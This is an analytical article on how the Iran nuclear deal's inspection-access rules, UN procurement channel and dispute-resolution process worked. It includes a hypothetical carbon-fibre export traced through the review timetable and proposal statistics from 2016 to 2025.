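They still disagreed about small centrifuge plants. Albright believed Iran could remove tens of advanced machines, or at most a few hundred, from a specially built site with a system to contain leaks. The Energy Department official said any centrifuge testing would leave contamination that was very hard to clean up. No public test has settled this. Robert Einhorn, a former American negotiator who wanted a shorter limit, said that the more significant the secret work, the harder it would be to remove the evidence, which is probably the fairest summary.

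To make up for the long deadline, Albright suggested that the six powers immediately slow nuclear cooperation and approvals of exports to Iran if it delayed access beyond 24 hours. This was sensible because they could do it without renegotiating Section Q or waiting for a vote.

### The sites Iran closed to inspectors in 2020

In January 2019 the IAEA began asking Iran about possible undeclared nuclear material and activities at three locations, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Board Presses Iran*. The agency spent a year trying to get answers in this clarification stage, for which Section Q has no deadline. In January 2020 it requested access to two of the locations to take samples, and Iran refused.

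KSL's *UN watchdog* reported that the suspected activities dated from the early 2000s and that Iran suggested the IAEA had no legal basis to inspect the sites. The agency's 35-member Board of Governors had closed an investigation into Iran's past weapons work in December 2015. But the new investigation concerned whether Iran had declared all its nuclear material, as its inspection agreement required, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities*. FDD's *Iran Uses the JCPOA as Pretext to Block Access* (2020) argued that a legally binding agreement obliged the agency to pursue that question.

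IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi reported Iran's refusal to the agency's Board in March and again in June, and the Board then passed a resolution calling on Iran to give prompt access. Iran said in June that it was willing to cooperate but wanted to resolve some "legal ambiguities", according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran, IAEA Reach Agreement*. On 26 August, Grossi and the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation announced in Tehran that Iran would "voluntarily" open both sites. By then at least 208 days had passed since the request for access.

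In return, Iran got a joint statement with the IAEA (2020) that the agency had no further questions or requests for access to undeclared locations "in this present context". Grossi told reporters the same day that the agency might ask again if it received new information.

Radio Farda (2020) reported that inspectors were due to take samples at the second site in September. They found human-made uranium particles at both sites, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *The IAEA's Latest Iran NPT Safeguards Report*. Unnamed diplomats quoted in Israel Hayom's *IAEA says it found uranium traces at 2 sites* (2021) said that Iran had blamed contaminated equipment brought from elsewhere, but that the particles did not match. Iran had known for months which places inspectors wanted to see, and if the activities did date from the early 2000s, the uranium had remained detectable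 for well over a decade. This is good evidence for Moniz and Rauf on nuclear traces, but it does not weaken the critics' point about explosives tests without uranium.

### Why the commission probably never voted on access

The joint statement bases the visits on Iran's inspection agreement and the Additional Protocol, and it mentions neither Section Q nor the Joint Commission. Section Q could have applied, since it covers both suspected nuclear material at undeclared locations and Iran's existing inspection obligations. The agency could also have contacted the commission, because the Board had authorised it to consult and exchange information with that body (IAEA, 2020).

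The Board was probably the better choice. At the Board, the agency could rely on a binding agreement instead of a political promise, and Iran could not veto a resolution. In the commission, the Europeans no longer had five votes, and even a successful vote might have led to a measure short of a visit.

The commission probably never held a vote under Section Q. No such vote appears to have become public, even though the 2020 dispute was an obvious occasion for one. This is not certain because the commission's work was confidential, and participants may have discussed access, or even started the procedure, without outsiders finding out.

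Iran may have let inspectors in before a vote was necessary because it knew it would lose one, in which case the rule worked. The timing fits this explanation, since the long refusal came after the American departure had removed the Western majority. But by January 2020 Iran had also announced that it no longer accepted any operational limits on its nuclear programme, according to Crisis Group, so it had other reasons to be less cooperative. It is equally plausible that nobody used the procedure because nobody expected it to succeed.

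Iran accepted in writing that other governments could outvote it on access to its own territory, although only after it had secured a long deadline and the possibility of an alternative to inspection. That acceptance is better evidence than the rule's lack of use, because without a vote nobody could learn whether Iran would have opened a site after losing, or whether all five Western members would have voted together.

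## How a sale to Iran was reviewed in the procurement channel

Before a country let a company sell Iran nuclear goods or dual-use items (goods with both civilian uses and uses in a weapons programme), it had to get approval through what the deal calls the procurement channel. Any one of seven states, including Iran, could block a sale, whereas five members could outvote Iran on access to suspected sites. The approval requirement was binding under paragraph 2 of Annex B to Resolution 2231. It was to last until 18 October 2025, or until the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful use if that came sooner, according to the UN Security Council's briefing slides, *Implementation of Security Council Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2017).

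Stewart (2016) pointed out in *The Iranian nuclear procurement channel*, a King's College London analysis, that Iran had built its nuclear programme largely with goods it obtained illicitly. The channel gave it a lawful way to buy such goods. The UN Security Council asked the commission to review proposals "with a view to recommending approval" if they were consistent with the deal. The review therefore favoured approval from the start, although the voting rules let any of the seven refuse a sale.

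### What needed approval

The channel covered everything on two lists kept by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of countries that coordinate their nuclear export rules. The Trigger List contains items with a clear nuclear purpose, such as reactors and complete centrifuges. The dual-use list includes carbon fibre, vacuum pressure gauges and certain sealed valves, which the petrochemical and aerospace industries also use. Stewart therefore expected many purchases by ordinary Iranian industry to go through the channel.

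States also needed approval for related services, including training, technical help, finance, investment and brokering. Stewart thought it unusual to extend this requirement to dual-use goods, and expected it to cause trouble for banks, insurers and shipping companies. The host country also needed approval if Iran wanted to buy a stake in a uranium mine or a nuclear business abroad.

Goods on neither list also needed approval if the exporting state decided that they could contribute to activities inconsistent with the deal. This mattered because, according to Stewart, most of the cases that reached the UN's expert panel under the earlier sanctions had involved unlisted goods. But if the exporting state saw no risk in a shipment, or did not look, the commission might never hear of it.

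Some nuclear trade was exempt. A country could supply equipment and finished low-enriched fuel for light-water reactors, the most common type of power reactor, and only had to notify the Security Council within ten days of the sale. The same applied to dual-use items for exclusive use in such reactors. Three projects that the deal provided for were also exempt: modifying two groups of centrifuges at Fordow to make stable isotopes, exchanging Iran's surplus enriched uranium for natural uranium, and rebuilding the Arak reactor. For these, states were to notify both the Council and the commission ten days in advance, according to the Joint Commission's *Information on the Procurement Channel* (2017).

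An exporter of exempt goods still had to have the right to check how Iran used them. States also used the exemptions. In the second half of 2022, the Security Council received eight notifications of activities that needed no approval, while no new proposal went through the channel (UN Security Council, 2022).

### An invented sale of carbon fibre

Suppose an Italian company wants to sell two tonnes of carbon fibre to a factory near Isfahan that makes fuel tanks for gas-powered buses. This is a civilian use, but carbon fibre is also suitable for the rotors of advanced centrifuges, so other governments will want to know that the factory uses all of it for tanks.

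The company applies to the Italian export authority, and Italy submits the proposal, because the company cannot apply directly to the Security Council or the commission. If the fibre comes from another country or travels through one, Italy can list the other companies and states on the same form, and the approval will cover them. Directly related payments, transport and insurance may also count as approved, but Italy has to report them beforehand. Italy may include several goods in one proposal, but the seven states will then approve or refuse all of them together.

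Italy must describe the fibre, identify the exporter and the importer, and state how and where the factory will use the fibre. According to the commission's optional form, it should avoid descriptions as vague as "tools" or a product name alone. Italy must also confirm that it has met the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, which include controls on passing goods to someone else. An incomplete proposal would probably fail, but Italy can send the export licence number, contract date and transport details later, as long as it does so before shipment.

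The most unusual document is the end-use certificate, which the factory signs first and an Iranian government body signs second. For a civilian factory, that body is the Ministry of Industry, Mine and Trade. If the fibre were for Iran's nuclear programme, the Atomic Energy Organisation of Iran would sign instead. The commission's guidance required the certificate to be on the ministry's letterhead and did not allow digital signatures.

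The factory has to choose one of four descriptions on the Joint Commission's model certificate: it will use the goods as they arrive, build them into named products, resell them to named customers, or return them after a trade fair. Here it would choose the second, name the bus tanks, and give the workshop's address, which may differ from that of its head office. The ministry promises that Iran will not use the fibre, or any copy of it, in weapons of mass destruction or missiles, and that nobody will transfer it within Iran without Italy's consent.

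Normally only the buyer signs such an undertaking. Stewart explained that the government's signature allowed the commission to hold Iran responsible if someone diverted the goods, though he also warned that the power to sign could encourage corruption. A certificate cannot detect diversion, but the government's signature would make it harder for Iran to blame a private company acting alone if the fibre later turned up in a centrifuge workshop.

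### The review, day by day

Italy emails the proposal to the Security Council on Monday 18 September 2017. The Council immediately forwards it to the Coordinator, who has one working day to send it to the Procurement Working Group. The seven states in that group normally met in Vienna every three weeks. The review period starts only when the Coordinator sends the proposal. If Italy had written in a UN language that needed translation, the UN would have translated the papers first.

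The table shows the longest route the proposal could take, ignoring public holidays.

| Date in 2017 | Working day | Step | Effect of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September | 0 | The Coordinator circulates the proposal | |
| 17 October | 20 | Each state approves, rejects or requests 10 more days | Not yet consent |
| 31 October | 30 | The extended review ends | Counts as approval |
| 7 November | 35 | If a state has objected, two states may ask the full commission to decide | The commission recommends refusal |
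| 21 November | 45 | The commission decides by consensus | The commission recommends refusal |
| 28 November | 50 | The Security Council may reject the recommendation | The recommendation stands |

Most of these steps are unnecessary if nobody objects. If all seven states approve by 17 October, the Coordinator informs the Council the next day, and Italy has its approval on 25 October unless the Council intervenes. If any state asks for more time, the review ends on 31 October instead. A state that has not answered by then is treated as having agreed, so a government could not block a sale by failing to respond.

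The commission's internal rules did not cover cases where a state was silent on day 20 and nobody had asked for an extension. Under Annex IV, silence counted as consent only at the end of day 30. The most sensible reading is that the proposal stayed pending until then.

Under the internal rules, an objection by day 20 ruled out an extension, even if another state wanted one. Suppose the United States rejects the sale on 17 October because it doubts that the factory needs so much fibre. Two states then have until 24 October to refer the proposal to the full commission, which has until 7 November to decide. The later dates in the table apply if the objection comes during a ten-day extension.

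Annex IV required at least two parties to refer a refusal to the commission, although Stewart wrote that any party could. Iran therefore could not appeal alone and would need a partner, such as Russia or China. A single participant did have a separate right to open a dispute over a procurement activity it considered inconsistent with the deal.

An appeal could not override an objection either, because the full commission also decided by consensus and the United States could object again. The appeal did allow ten more working days to persuade it. Annex IV also said an objecting state "should" give the commission relevant information about its objection, as long as confidential material was protected. In the working group, giving this information was optional.

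If the seven states agreed that the fibre was outside the channel's scope, the Coordinator could return the proposal without a recommendation. Otherwise the commission had to recommend approval or refusal. It could not recommend, for example, that Italy sell half the amount.

### The Coordinator's missing vote

The E3/EU+3 and Iran did not explain in Annex IV why the Coordinator had no vote on sales. They may have wanted a neutral party to count the states' answers, but the EU had a vote on most other commission business, which it also coordinated.

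A more likely reason for excluding the EU is that national governments issue export licences, and the EU's diplomatic service was not a licensing authority. Stewart expected each participating government to review a proposal as if it were a licence application, and thought each might need several specialists if there were many proposals. Because decisions needed consensus, excluding the EU also left one fewer member that could object.

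### Silence in the Security Council

The commission's recommendation took effect unless the Security Council adopted a resolution rejecting it within five working days of receiving it. Under the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2016), any Council member could request a vote and was supposed to explain why.

This reversed the Council's normal procedure for Resolution 2231. On most other matters, the Council tried to decide by consensus and gave members at least five working days to object. In the procurement channel, an objection alone could not stop a sale. The objecting member needed a majority for a resolution, which any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) could veto. All five also sat in the working group and had either approved the sale or let it through, so the Council was unlikely to overturn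 it unless one of them changed its mind and the other four chose not to veto.

The same rule applied to a refusal. If the United States had blocked the carbon fibre in Vienna, the Council would have confirmed the refusal by doing nothing, and an American veto could have defeated any attempt to reverse it. Other Council members had a better chance of influencing the decision earlier, because they received the proposal at the same time as the Coordinator and the Council had invited them to send information and opinions to the commission.

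Resolution 2231 and Annex IV set slightly different deadlines. The resolution requests a recommendation within 20 working days, or 30 with an extension, while Annex IV allows 35, or 45 if the full commission considers the proposal. The resolution's timetable left no time for an appeal after an extended review. This would have mattered only for contested sales, and the resolution requested its deadline but did not require it.

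According to the UN Security Council's July 2017 briefing, proposals took 46 calendar days from submission to notice of a decision, presumably on average. The invented sale would take 37 days if the last of the seven approvals arrived on day 20, or 51 if the states used the extension and nobody objected. So some real proposals probably needed an extension or spent time in translation.

A refusal was not necessarily final. The Coordinator could collect the states' questions and send them to Italy through the Council, and Italy could resubmit the proposal under its original reference number with an explanation of what had changed. Italy could also withdraw the proposal before a decision. *Six-month report of the Facilitator* (Oyarzun Marchesi, 2016) records that the first proposal reached the Council on 26 April 2016 and that the state behind it withdrew it on 1 June. Oyarzun Marchesi, the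 Spanish diplomat who managed this work for the Council that year, gave no reason for the withdrawal.

### Delivery and the two checks afterwards

If the Council approves the sale, it sends Italy a letter with a reference number, which the company can show to customs and other authorities along the route. Italy supplies the licence number, contract date and transport details if it has not already done so, and the company ships the fibre. A new shipping route requires only updated information. If the order grows from two tonnes to three during the review, Italy may have to start again, and adding a product always requires a new proposal.

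The list an item was on determined who could check it in Iran. Iran had to give the IAEA access to the places where it intended to use Trigger List items. Stewart expected the agency to choose which imports to check and to combine these visits with its other inspections.

Iran had to let the exporting state verify how dual-use items were used. Italy would therefore need to secure the right to visit the factory before submitting the proposal, and be able to exercise that right effectively. Its officials could compare the amount of fibre delivered with the number of tanks produced and the fibre still in stock. They could ask the commission for experts to help, and the commission could also decide that experts were necessary when it approved a sale.

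The commission left the practical details to Italy and Iran. It set no schedule for visits. The texts gave exporting states a right to verify but did not clearly oblige them to do so, though Stewart thought they would have to in some cases. He warned that verification could be expensive enough to deter some countries from selling to Iran. A country that did sell might also have been reluctant to check, since a bad result would embarrass its customer and could end the trade.

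The IAEA received copies of proposals only if the goods were for Iran's nuclear programme, and it could then observe part of the working group's meetings. It would not receive the carbon fibre proposal, because the fibre was for bus tanks, and the procurement rules gave it no access to the tank factory. The channel relied on Italy to detect any transfer of fibre from the factory to a secret centrifuge workshop.

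If Iran wanted the same fibre for its centrifuges at Natanz, the IAEA would see the proposal, but Italy would still hold the right to verify how the fibre was used. The IAEA's lack of that right would matter less at Natanz because its inspectors could already visit the site daily. Iran's promises in Annex IV to allow checks covered only goods on the two lists. Resolution 2231 still required exporters of other goods to have a right to verify their use, but they had to negotiate that right with Iran.

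### Protecting the exporter's business

When Italy submits the proposal, it reveals a company's customer and product to seven governments and to the members of the Security Council. Several of the seven have carbon-fibre producers, so a company might reasonably worry that a rival would learn about the order and offer the factory a lower price.

Oyarzun Marchesi wrote that his office and the UN Secretariat handled procurement papers under the Secretary-General's 2007 instructions on sensitive information. Council members also had to keep the documents confidential.

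The Joint Commission added a short public statement on confidentiality in 2016. Its participants promised to respect proprietary rights, not to "take commercial advantage" of what they read, and to prevent unauthorised disclosure, with physical security where appropriate. The Coordinator would mark the papers "PWG in Confidence", short for Procurement Working Group.

The statement sets no penalty for a government that breaks these promises, and no procedure for a company that suspects a leak. Leaving sensitive information out of the proposal probably protected companies better. Exporters did not have to disclose the price, for example. Stewart considered this a compromise, because it protected the company but made the proposal harder to assess. An unusually high price for ordinary carbon fibre might suggest that the buyer had a purpose it did not want to declare.

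## What the procurement channel handled from 2016 to 2025

Five states, some of them outside the deal, submitted only 52 proposals in the channel's first eight years. The Security Council approved 37 and refused 5, and the exporting states withdrew the other 10, according to the UN Security Council's *Sixteenth six-month report of the Facilitator* (2023). (The facilitator is the diplomat who manages this work for the Council.)

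These are probably the final totals, because the channel ended in 2025 and, according to the UN Security Council's *Report of the Joint Commission to the Security Council* (2025), the commission had no proposals under review between December 2024 and late May 2025. A state could still have submitted one earlier in 2024. The Procurement Working Group kept meeting during this time. By May 2025 it had met 99 times, almost twice for every proposal it received.

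### Proposals by period

The commission reported to the Council about every six months. The table draws on its reports of December 2016, June 2017, December 2017, June 2018, December 2018, December 2019 and December 2020. The facilitators provided the remaining figures, some of them in the UN Security Council's *Seventh six-month report of the Facilitator* (2019).

| Period | Submitted | Approved | Rejected | Withdrawn |
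|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–July 2016 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| July–December 2016 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| December 2016–June 2017 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| June–November 2017 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Six proposals pending in December 2016 or June 2017 | | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| December 2017–June 2018 | 13 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| June–November 2018 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| December 2018–June 2019 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| June–December 2019 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
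| June–December 2020 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| December 2019–June 2020 and December 2020–December 2023, combined | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 52 | 37 | 5 | 10 |

Some proposals were still pending when a period ended, so the outcomes in a row do not always add up to the number submitted. The commission did not separately report the outcomes of six early proposals. These were calculated by subtraction from the totals for June 2018 in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Procurement Channel (Part 1)*, which lists 37 proposals, with 24 approved, 3 rejected, 7 withdrawn and 3 under review. The combined row near the bottom was also calculated by subtraction.

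States submitted 36 proposals in the two years to June 2018, and 15 in the following five and a half years. The reviewers do not seem to have caused this decline. Of the eight proposals submitted after early December 2019, the Council approved seven and the exporting state withdrew the other, even though Iran announced in January 2020 that it no longer accepted operational limits on its nuclear programme.

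*The JCPOA Procurement Channel* (2017), by the Vienna non-proliferation research centre VCDNP, describes a meeting where a UN official said that reviews had taken between 42 and 58 calendar days by mid-2017. By the end of 2023, the average was 50 days. Reviews stayed within the time limits, but the working group never had to handle many proposals at once.

The table leaves out requests to supply Iran with missile-related goods, which went directly to the Security Council under a different paragraph of Resolution 2231. A Council member made such a request in August 2019, but it failed because three others objected (UN Security Council, 2019).

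### What Iranian companies wanted to buy

The commission published numbers but kept the goods, companies and exporting states confidential. *Status of the Iran Nuclear Deal's Procurement Channel* (Albright and Stricker 2016, updated 2017) gives the best public account of these details, covering the first 16 proposals, up to mid-June 2017.

About two thirds of the 16 proposals came from Germany, and the rest from three other countries. Some German proposals appeared to involve equipment that Germany had, before the deal, refused to let companies sell to Iran. The goods included machine tools, a coordinate measuring machine (which checks the dimensions of finished parts), frequency changers, capacitors, carbon fibre and a plunger pump. Factories use all of these, but machine tools can also make centrifuge parts, and frequency changers can control the speed of centrifuge motors.

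| Declared use in Iran | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Car industry | 6 |
| Exhibitions and demonstrations | 3 |
| Oil and gas industry | 2 |
| Aluminium cans | 1 |
| Cement | 1 |
| Dental industry | 1 |
| Pharmaceuticals | 1 |
| Nuclear industry | 1 |

In the only proposal for the nuclear industry, Russia wanted to supply yellowcake, a uranium concentrate, as payment for Iranian heavy water. This was probably the purchase of Russian natural uranium that the press reported in January 2017. Russia needed approval because the exemption for natural uranium covered only exchanges for Iran's surplus enriched uranium. The Council approved the sale.

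The drafters had not dealt with items that would stay in Iran only temporarily, such as the exhibition goods. One state asked the working group how to handle such items, and the commission added its answer to the public guidance in late 2016. One of the three exhibition proposals was withdrawn in 2016, so it was almost certainly the channel's first proposal.

The largest known request is missing from the statistics. Kazakhstan considered supplying Iran with 950 tonnes of natural uranium, but the six powers advised it not to submit a proposal because they would not approve one, according to people who spoke to Albright and Stricker. The six powers could therefore block a sale without recording a refusal. Exporters may likewise have made some of the ten withdrawals after learning that a government objected, but the commission did not publish the reasons.

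### Why there were so few proposals

Before the channel opened, many officials expected far more requests than it received. In *New Guidance on U.N. Procurement Channel Raises Larger Questions* (2016), the Wisconsin Project, an American group that tracks weapons-related trade, warned that requests could overwhelm the working group. Two years later, speakers at another Vienna meeting agreed that the number had fallen short of expectations, according to VCDNP's *JCPOA Procurement Channel* (2018). Those expectations were only guesses, since no comparable channel had existed before.

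Some delay was inevitable. Behzad Saberi, who represented Iran in the working group, told the 2017 meeting that serious preparations had begun only after Implementation Day, and that Iran had needed time to decide which ministries would sign end-use certificates. Companies also had to negotiate contracts before their governments could submit proposals. The rise from one proposal in the first half of 2016 to thirteen in early 2018 fits this explanation well.

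Another reason Saberi gave, unrelated to the channel's design, was that Iranian industry wanted fewer foreign goods than expected. He said that after years of sanctions, companies had learned to make what they needed or had changed their production lines to avoid restricted items. He gave no figures, and as an Iranian official, he had reason to emphasise his country's self-reliance. But he was also admitting that a benefit Iran had bargained for was less useful than it had hoped, which makes his claim more credible.

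Finance was another obstacle. The Washington Institute wrote that international banks were reluctant to deal with Iran at all, and even less willing to finance dual-use goods. This is plausible, particularly because the approval requirement covered financing as well as goods, but the institute did not identify any sale that failed because a bank refused to finance it. Albright and Stricker suggested notifying banks and financial regulators of approved and rejected proposals so that banks would be suspicious of sales without approval. The same notices could also have reassured banks about approved sales.

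There is better evidence that some exporters and governments did not understand the rules. In June 2017, eighteen months after the channel opened, the Council's facilitator still considered practical guidance and outreach a priority. Iran's UN ambassador complained in June 2018 that some governments were unaware of the requirements. Albright and Stricker pointed out that a surprising number of countries had no effective export controls, so officials there might not recognise a listed item.

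However, ignorance of the channel cannot explain why well-informed countries did not use it. Dutch export officials could explain the procedure to diplomats, yet by April 2018 the Netherlands had never used it. Information was also available to companies that looked for it. According to Oyarzun Marchesi, the UN's web page on Resolution 2231 had received at least 70,000 page views by July 2016, when the Council had received only one proposal, though many of those visitors were surely not exporters.

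American sanctions best explain the decline after 2018, but not the low numbers before it. The United States left the working group on 9 May 2018 and restored its sanctions in August and November. The sanctions covered Iran's car and energy industries, which were the declared buyers in eight of the first 16 proposals. A German machine-tool maker, for example, could now lose its American customers for selling to an Iranian car factory, even if the Security Council had approved the sale.

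*In the Scramble to Save the Iran Deal, Don't Forget Procurement* (DeLozier, 2018) treats this link cautiously because the channel had received only five proposals in the latest period and had never been busy. DeLozier expected the next reports to give a clearer answer. They recorded two new proposals and then none, which supports the explanation, although numbers this small can fall by chance.

Iran and Russia both blamed the United States. In a June 2019 letter, summarised by the UN Security Council, Russia called the "overt threat" of sanctions against exporters complying with a Council decision unprecedented, and proposed special mechanisms to protect those exporters. The working group had been discussing practical measures to keep the channel stable since January, but there is little sign that they worked. Both governments had political reasons to blame the United States, but the timing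 and the industries involved support their claim.

The least innocent explanation is that Iranian buyers had other suppliers and did not need the channel. The Washington Institute thought Iran had kept its smuggling networks after the deal because lawful suppliers and banks remained hard to find. The networks in turn gave those suppliers and banks a reason to stay away. This could have happened alongside all the other causes, and there is some direct evidence of purchases outside the channel.

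### Alleged purchases outside the channel

In April 2018 the United Arab Emirates told the UN that it had seized four shipments bound for Iran between May 2016 and December 2017. They contained 40 cylindrical pieces of tungsten, ten capacitors, a titanium rod and a mass spectrometer, which can measure the isotopes in a sample. Soon afterwards the United States told the UN that Iran had illicitly obtained carbon fibre and aluminium alloys, including about fifty tonnes of the alloys.

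The Emirati authorities had the goods, so it was possible to examine them, and the goods had presumably not reached Iran. (DeLozier later wrote that Iran had received them, which seems to be a mistake.) The American allegation, by contrast, concerned goods that Iran had supposedly already obtained, so it was more serious but harder for outsiders to check.

The UN Secretariat asked the countries that had made the goods whether they met the technical specifications on the control lists. This mattered because a capacitor, for example, needs approval only if its performance exceeds certain limits. DeLozier summarised the answers in the UN's reports of December 2018:

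| Goods | Who made the allegation | Position in December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Tungsten pieces | United Arab Emirates | Manufacturing country said they did not need approval |
| Capacitors | United Arab Emirates | Manufacturing country said they did not need approval |
| Mass spectrometer | United Arab Emirates | Manufacturing country said it did need approval, but was still reviewing the case |
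| Titanium rod | United Arab Emirates | No further information |
| Carbon fibre | United States | Secretariat had asked for clarification |
| Aluminium alloys | United States | Secretariat had asked for clarification |

More than seven months after the Emirati report, the UN had provisional confirmation that one item, the spectrometer, had needed approval. If that finding held, it would show that an exporter had bypassed a binding rule. It would not prove that Iran wanted the spectrometer for nuclear work, since ordinary laboratories also use such instruments.

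DeLozier's main criticism was that nobody checked the manufacturing country's answer. A government might have been embarrassed to admit that one of its companies had broken the rules, and neither the UN nor the working group tested its technical claims. The Secretariat also did not name the countries, so outside experts could not easily question them.

The UN was better equipped to investigate under the earlier sanctions. A Security Council committee monitored compliance, and a panel of experts investigated suspected violations and published its findings. The Wisconsin Project considered the panel one of the most valuable sources on illicit Iranian purchases, and reported that both bodies were dissolved because Iran's negotiators insisted on it. The Secretariat took over some of the reporting but did not have the panel's powers. Albright and Stricker found that governments gave the Secretariat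 too little information and sometimes made it difficult to examine goods they had seized.

Iran did not accept responsibility for these purchases. Its ambassador wrote in June 2018 that the exporting state had to seek approval, which was correct under Resolution 2231. The Washington Institute called his letter brazen, because Iran could have refused goods that arrived without approval. The institute had the better argument about good faith, but Iran had insisted during the negotiations on placing the duty on exporters, and the other governments had agreed.

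Other allegations concerned failed attempts to buy goods. Albright and Stricker wrote that Iran's atomic energy organisation had asked foreign suppliers at least twice for nuclear-related goods beyond what it needed, and that a government had detected both requests and intended to refuse them. They suspected that Iran was testing other countries' controls. The requests alone did not break the deal, and Iran had no duty to tell the commission about them. Albright and Stricker also cited German intelligence that Iran was still trying to buy equipment for its missile programme in 2016, but this is weaker evidence about nuclear purchases.

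### What a small number of proposals can show

Judging compliance from the number of proposals requires knowing how many sales needed approval. Five proposals in a half-year would mean that every exporter had complied if Iranian companies bought only five listed items abroad in that time, but if they bought fifty, nine in ten purchases would have bypassed the channel.

The Emirati seizures suggest that at least one exporter ignored the rules, but police catch only some smugglers, and nobody can tell from four shipments whether the police caught most of the smugglers or very few. A half-year without any allegations would be equally hard to interpret, because governments might have missed illicit purchases or kept their intelligence secret.

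A large number of proposals would not have proved compliance either. An Iranian company could have applied to buy a machine tool for a car factory and then passed it to a missile workshop. Albright and Stricker warned that Iran had previously used the car, oil and gas, and dental industries as cover for illicit purchases. Nine of the 16 proposals they described declared buyers in these industries, but that alone is not evidence that any of the nine was false.

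The figures also leave out much of the lawful nuclear trade, because work on Fordow, Arak and light-water reactors needed only a notification. In the first half of 2019 the Council received two new proposals and seven notifications, four for light-water reactors and three for Fordow. In the second half of 2023 it received no proposals but three notifications, so sensitive trade with Iran had not stopped.

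### Whether stricter rules would have helped

Albright and Stricker wanted the United States to refuse proposals by default until the channel was better established. It would make an exception only if the buyer had no links to Iran's military industries, particularly the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and someone would reliably check the goods in Iran afterwards. The United States could have done this alone while it was a member, because one objection was enough to block a sale.

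They made a good case that the commission should extend the review by several weeks. Officials told them that each government agency typically had one to five days to examine a proposal, which is very little time to trace the owners of an Iranian company. A government that ran out of time could refuse the proposal and invite the exporter to resubmit it. They also wanted each proposal to show whether another country had previously refused a similar sale. According to their sources, Russia had proposed deleting the records of past refusals.

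A presumption of refusal made sense as protection against false declarations, but it would have done little about purchases outside the channel, because smugglers would never have submitted a proposal. It would have affected exporters who followed the rules, who in 2017 were mostly German companies selling to civilian factories. Stricter reviews might even have encouraged Iranian buyers to use unlawful suppliers more often.

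Their proposals on checks were stronger. By mid-2017 they had found no report of any country visiting an Iranian factory to see how it was using approved goods. They doubted that every exporting country would make such visits, and named China as an example. They suggested letting any member of the working group carry out the checks and report the results to the Security Council and the IAEA, so that checks would no longer depend on the seller's government. But the change needed consensus in the commission, so Iran could have blocked it.

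They also wanted Iran to report every request it made to a foreign supplier for controlled goods. Of their ideas, this would have done the most to address purchases outside the channel, because it put a duty on the buyer as well as the seller. If a government then discovered a request that Iran had not reported, it would have had evidence of a breach without having to prove what the goods were for. Iran would have had to agree to this too, and it had already resisted such a duty in the negotiations.

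Officials who ran the channel judged it instead by whether governments could see a sensitive sale before it happened and object if they were worried. Klemen Polak, the EU official who coordinated the working group, said in 2017 that the channel appeared to be working properly, and speakers at the 2018 meeting called the procedure uncomplicated. As late as May 2025, the deal's remaining participants described the channel to the UN Security Council as a "transparency and confidence-building instrument" that also made trade possible.

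The channel handled the 52 proposals it received, and did so on time. This created confidence mostly among the participating governments, since the public reports did not identify the goods or the buyers. The channel also depended on exporters having a reason to apply, and American sanctions discouraged many of them from applying after 2018.

The Washington Institute, though critical of Iran, suggested in 2018 that the United States not sanction companies working on the exempt projects at Fordow and Arak or on the exchange of surplus uranium, and in return ask other governments to do more against smuggling. In May 2019 the United States allowed some work at Arak and Fordow to continue for renewable periods of 90 days, but threatened sanctions against anyone who took part in the uranium exchange. Neither the proposal nor the work the United States allowed included ordinary dual-use sales to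 Iranian factories, which had been most of the channel's business.

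## Complaints after the United States withdrew, 2018 to 2022

On 8 May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the deal and restore the sanctions it had lifted. Paragraph 36 of the JCPOA set out a timed procedure for complaints of non-performance, and over the next two years Iran and the E3 both claimed to have used it. They never agreed on who had used it first, and each denied that the other's complaint was valid.

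### From complaint to remedy in 35 days

The table sets out the steps in paragraph 36 of the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, assuming that nobody extends a deadline.

| Days | Who considers the complaint | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1–15 | The Joint Commission | Resolve it by consensus, or extend the period by consensus |
| 16–30 | Foreign ministers, if any participant asks | Resolve it, or extend the period by consensus |
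| 16–30 | An advisory board, if the complainant or the accused asks | Give a non-binding opinion |
| 31–35 | The Joint Commission again | Consider the board's opinion and try once more |
| After day 35 | The complainant alone | Stop performing its own commitments, notify the UN Security Council, or both |

The advisory board has three members and can work alongside the ministers or instead of them. Each side in the dispute appoints one member, and the third is independent. Iran Watch pointed out that the deal has no method for choosing the independent member. The deal also sets no deadline for appointments, so an accused government might delay the board by not appointing its member.

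No stage produces a binding finding. The accused participant has a vote in the commission, and the board can only advise. The complainant then decides for itself whether the issue has been resolved to its satisfaction and whether it "deems" the issue to be significant non-performance. France, for example, could have decided that a dispute over a few extra tonnes of heavy water was unresolved and amounted to significant non-performance, and no other participant could have overruled it.

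Paragraph 36 also allows Iran to complain about any of the E3/EU+3, but allows them to complain only about Iran. The commission's general functions in Annex IV cover non-performance by any participant, but they refer back to the paragraph 36 process. The E3 therefore had no clear way to bring a complaint against the United States, even though they openly regretted its withdrawal.

The deal's remedies suited Iran badly. If Iran notified the Security Council, it would risk bringing back UN sanctions against itself. Iran Watch concluded that American and European negotiators had designed the process to handle violations by Iran. The only useful remedy left to Iran was to stop meeting its commitments, which meant exceeding the nuclear limits the deal was supposed to secure.

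### A breach by a government that had left

Trump objected mainly to the deal's terms, such as the expiry dates on some limits and the lack of any limits on Iran's missiles. Paragraph 36 covers broken commitments, so it was of little use to a government that wanted a different agreement.

The United States does not seem to have lodged a complaint before it restored its sanctions. The E3 and Iran disagree about who complained first, but neither names the United States. In their notification to the UN Security Council, the E3 (2025) called their own complaint of January 2020 the "first ever referral". Iran's Foreign Ministry (2025) says Iran made the first complaint on 10 May 2018, two days after Trump announced the withdrawal.

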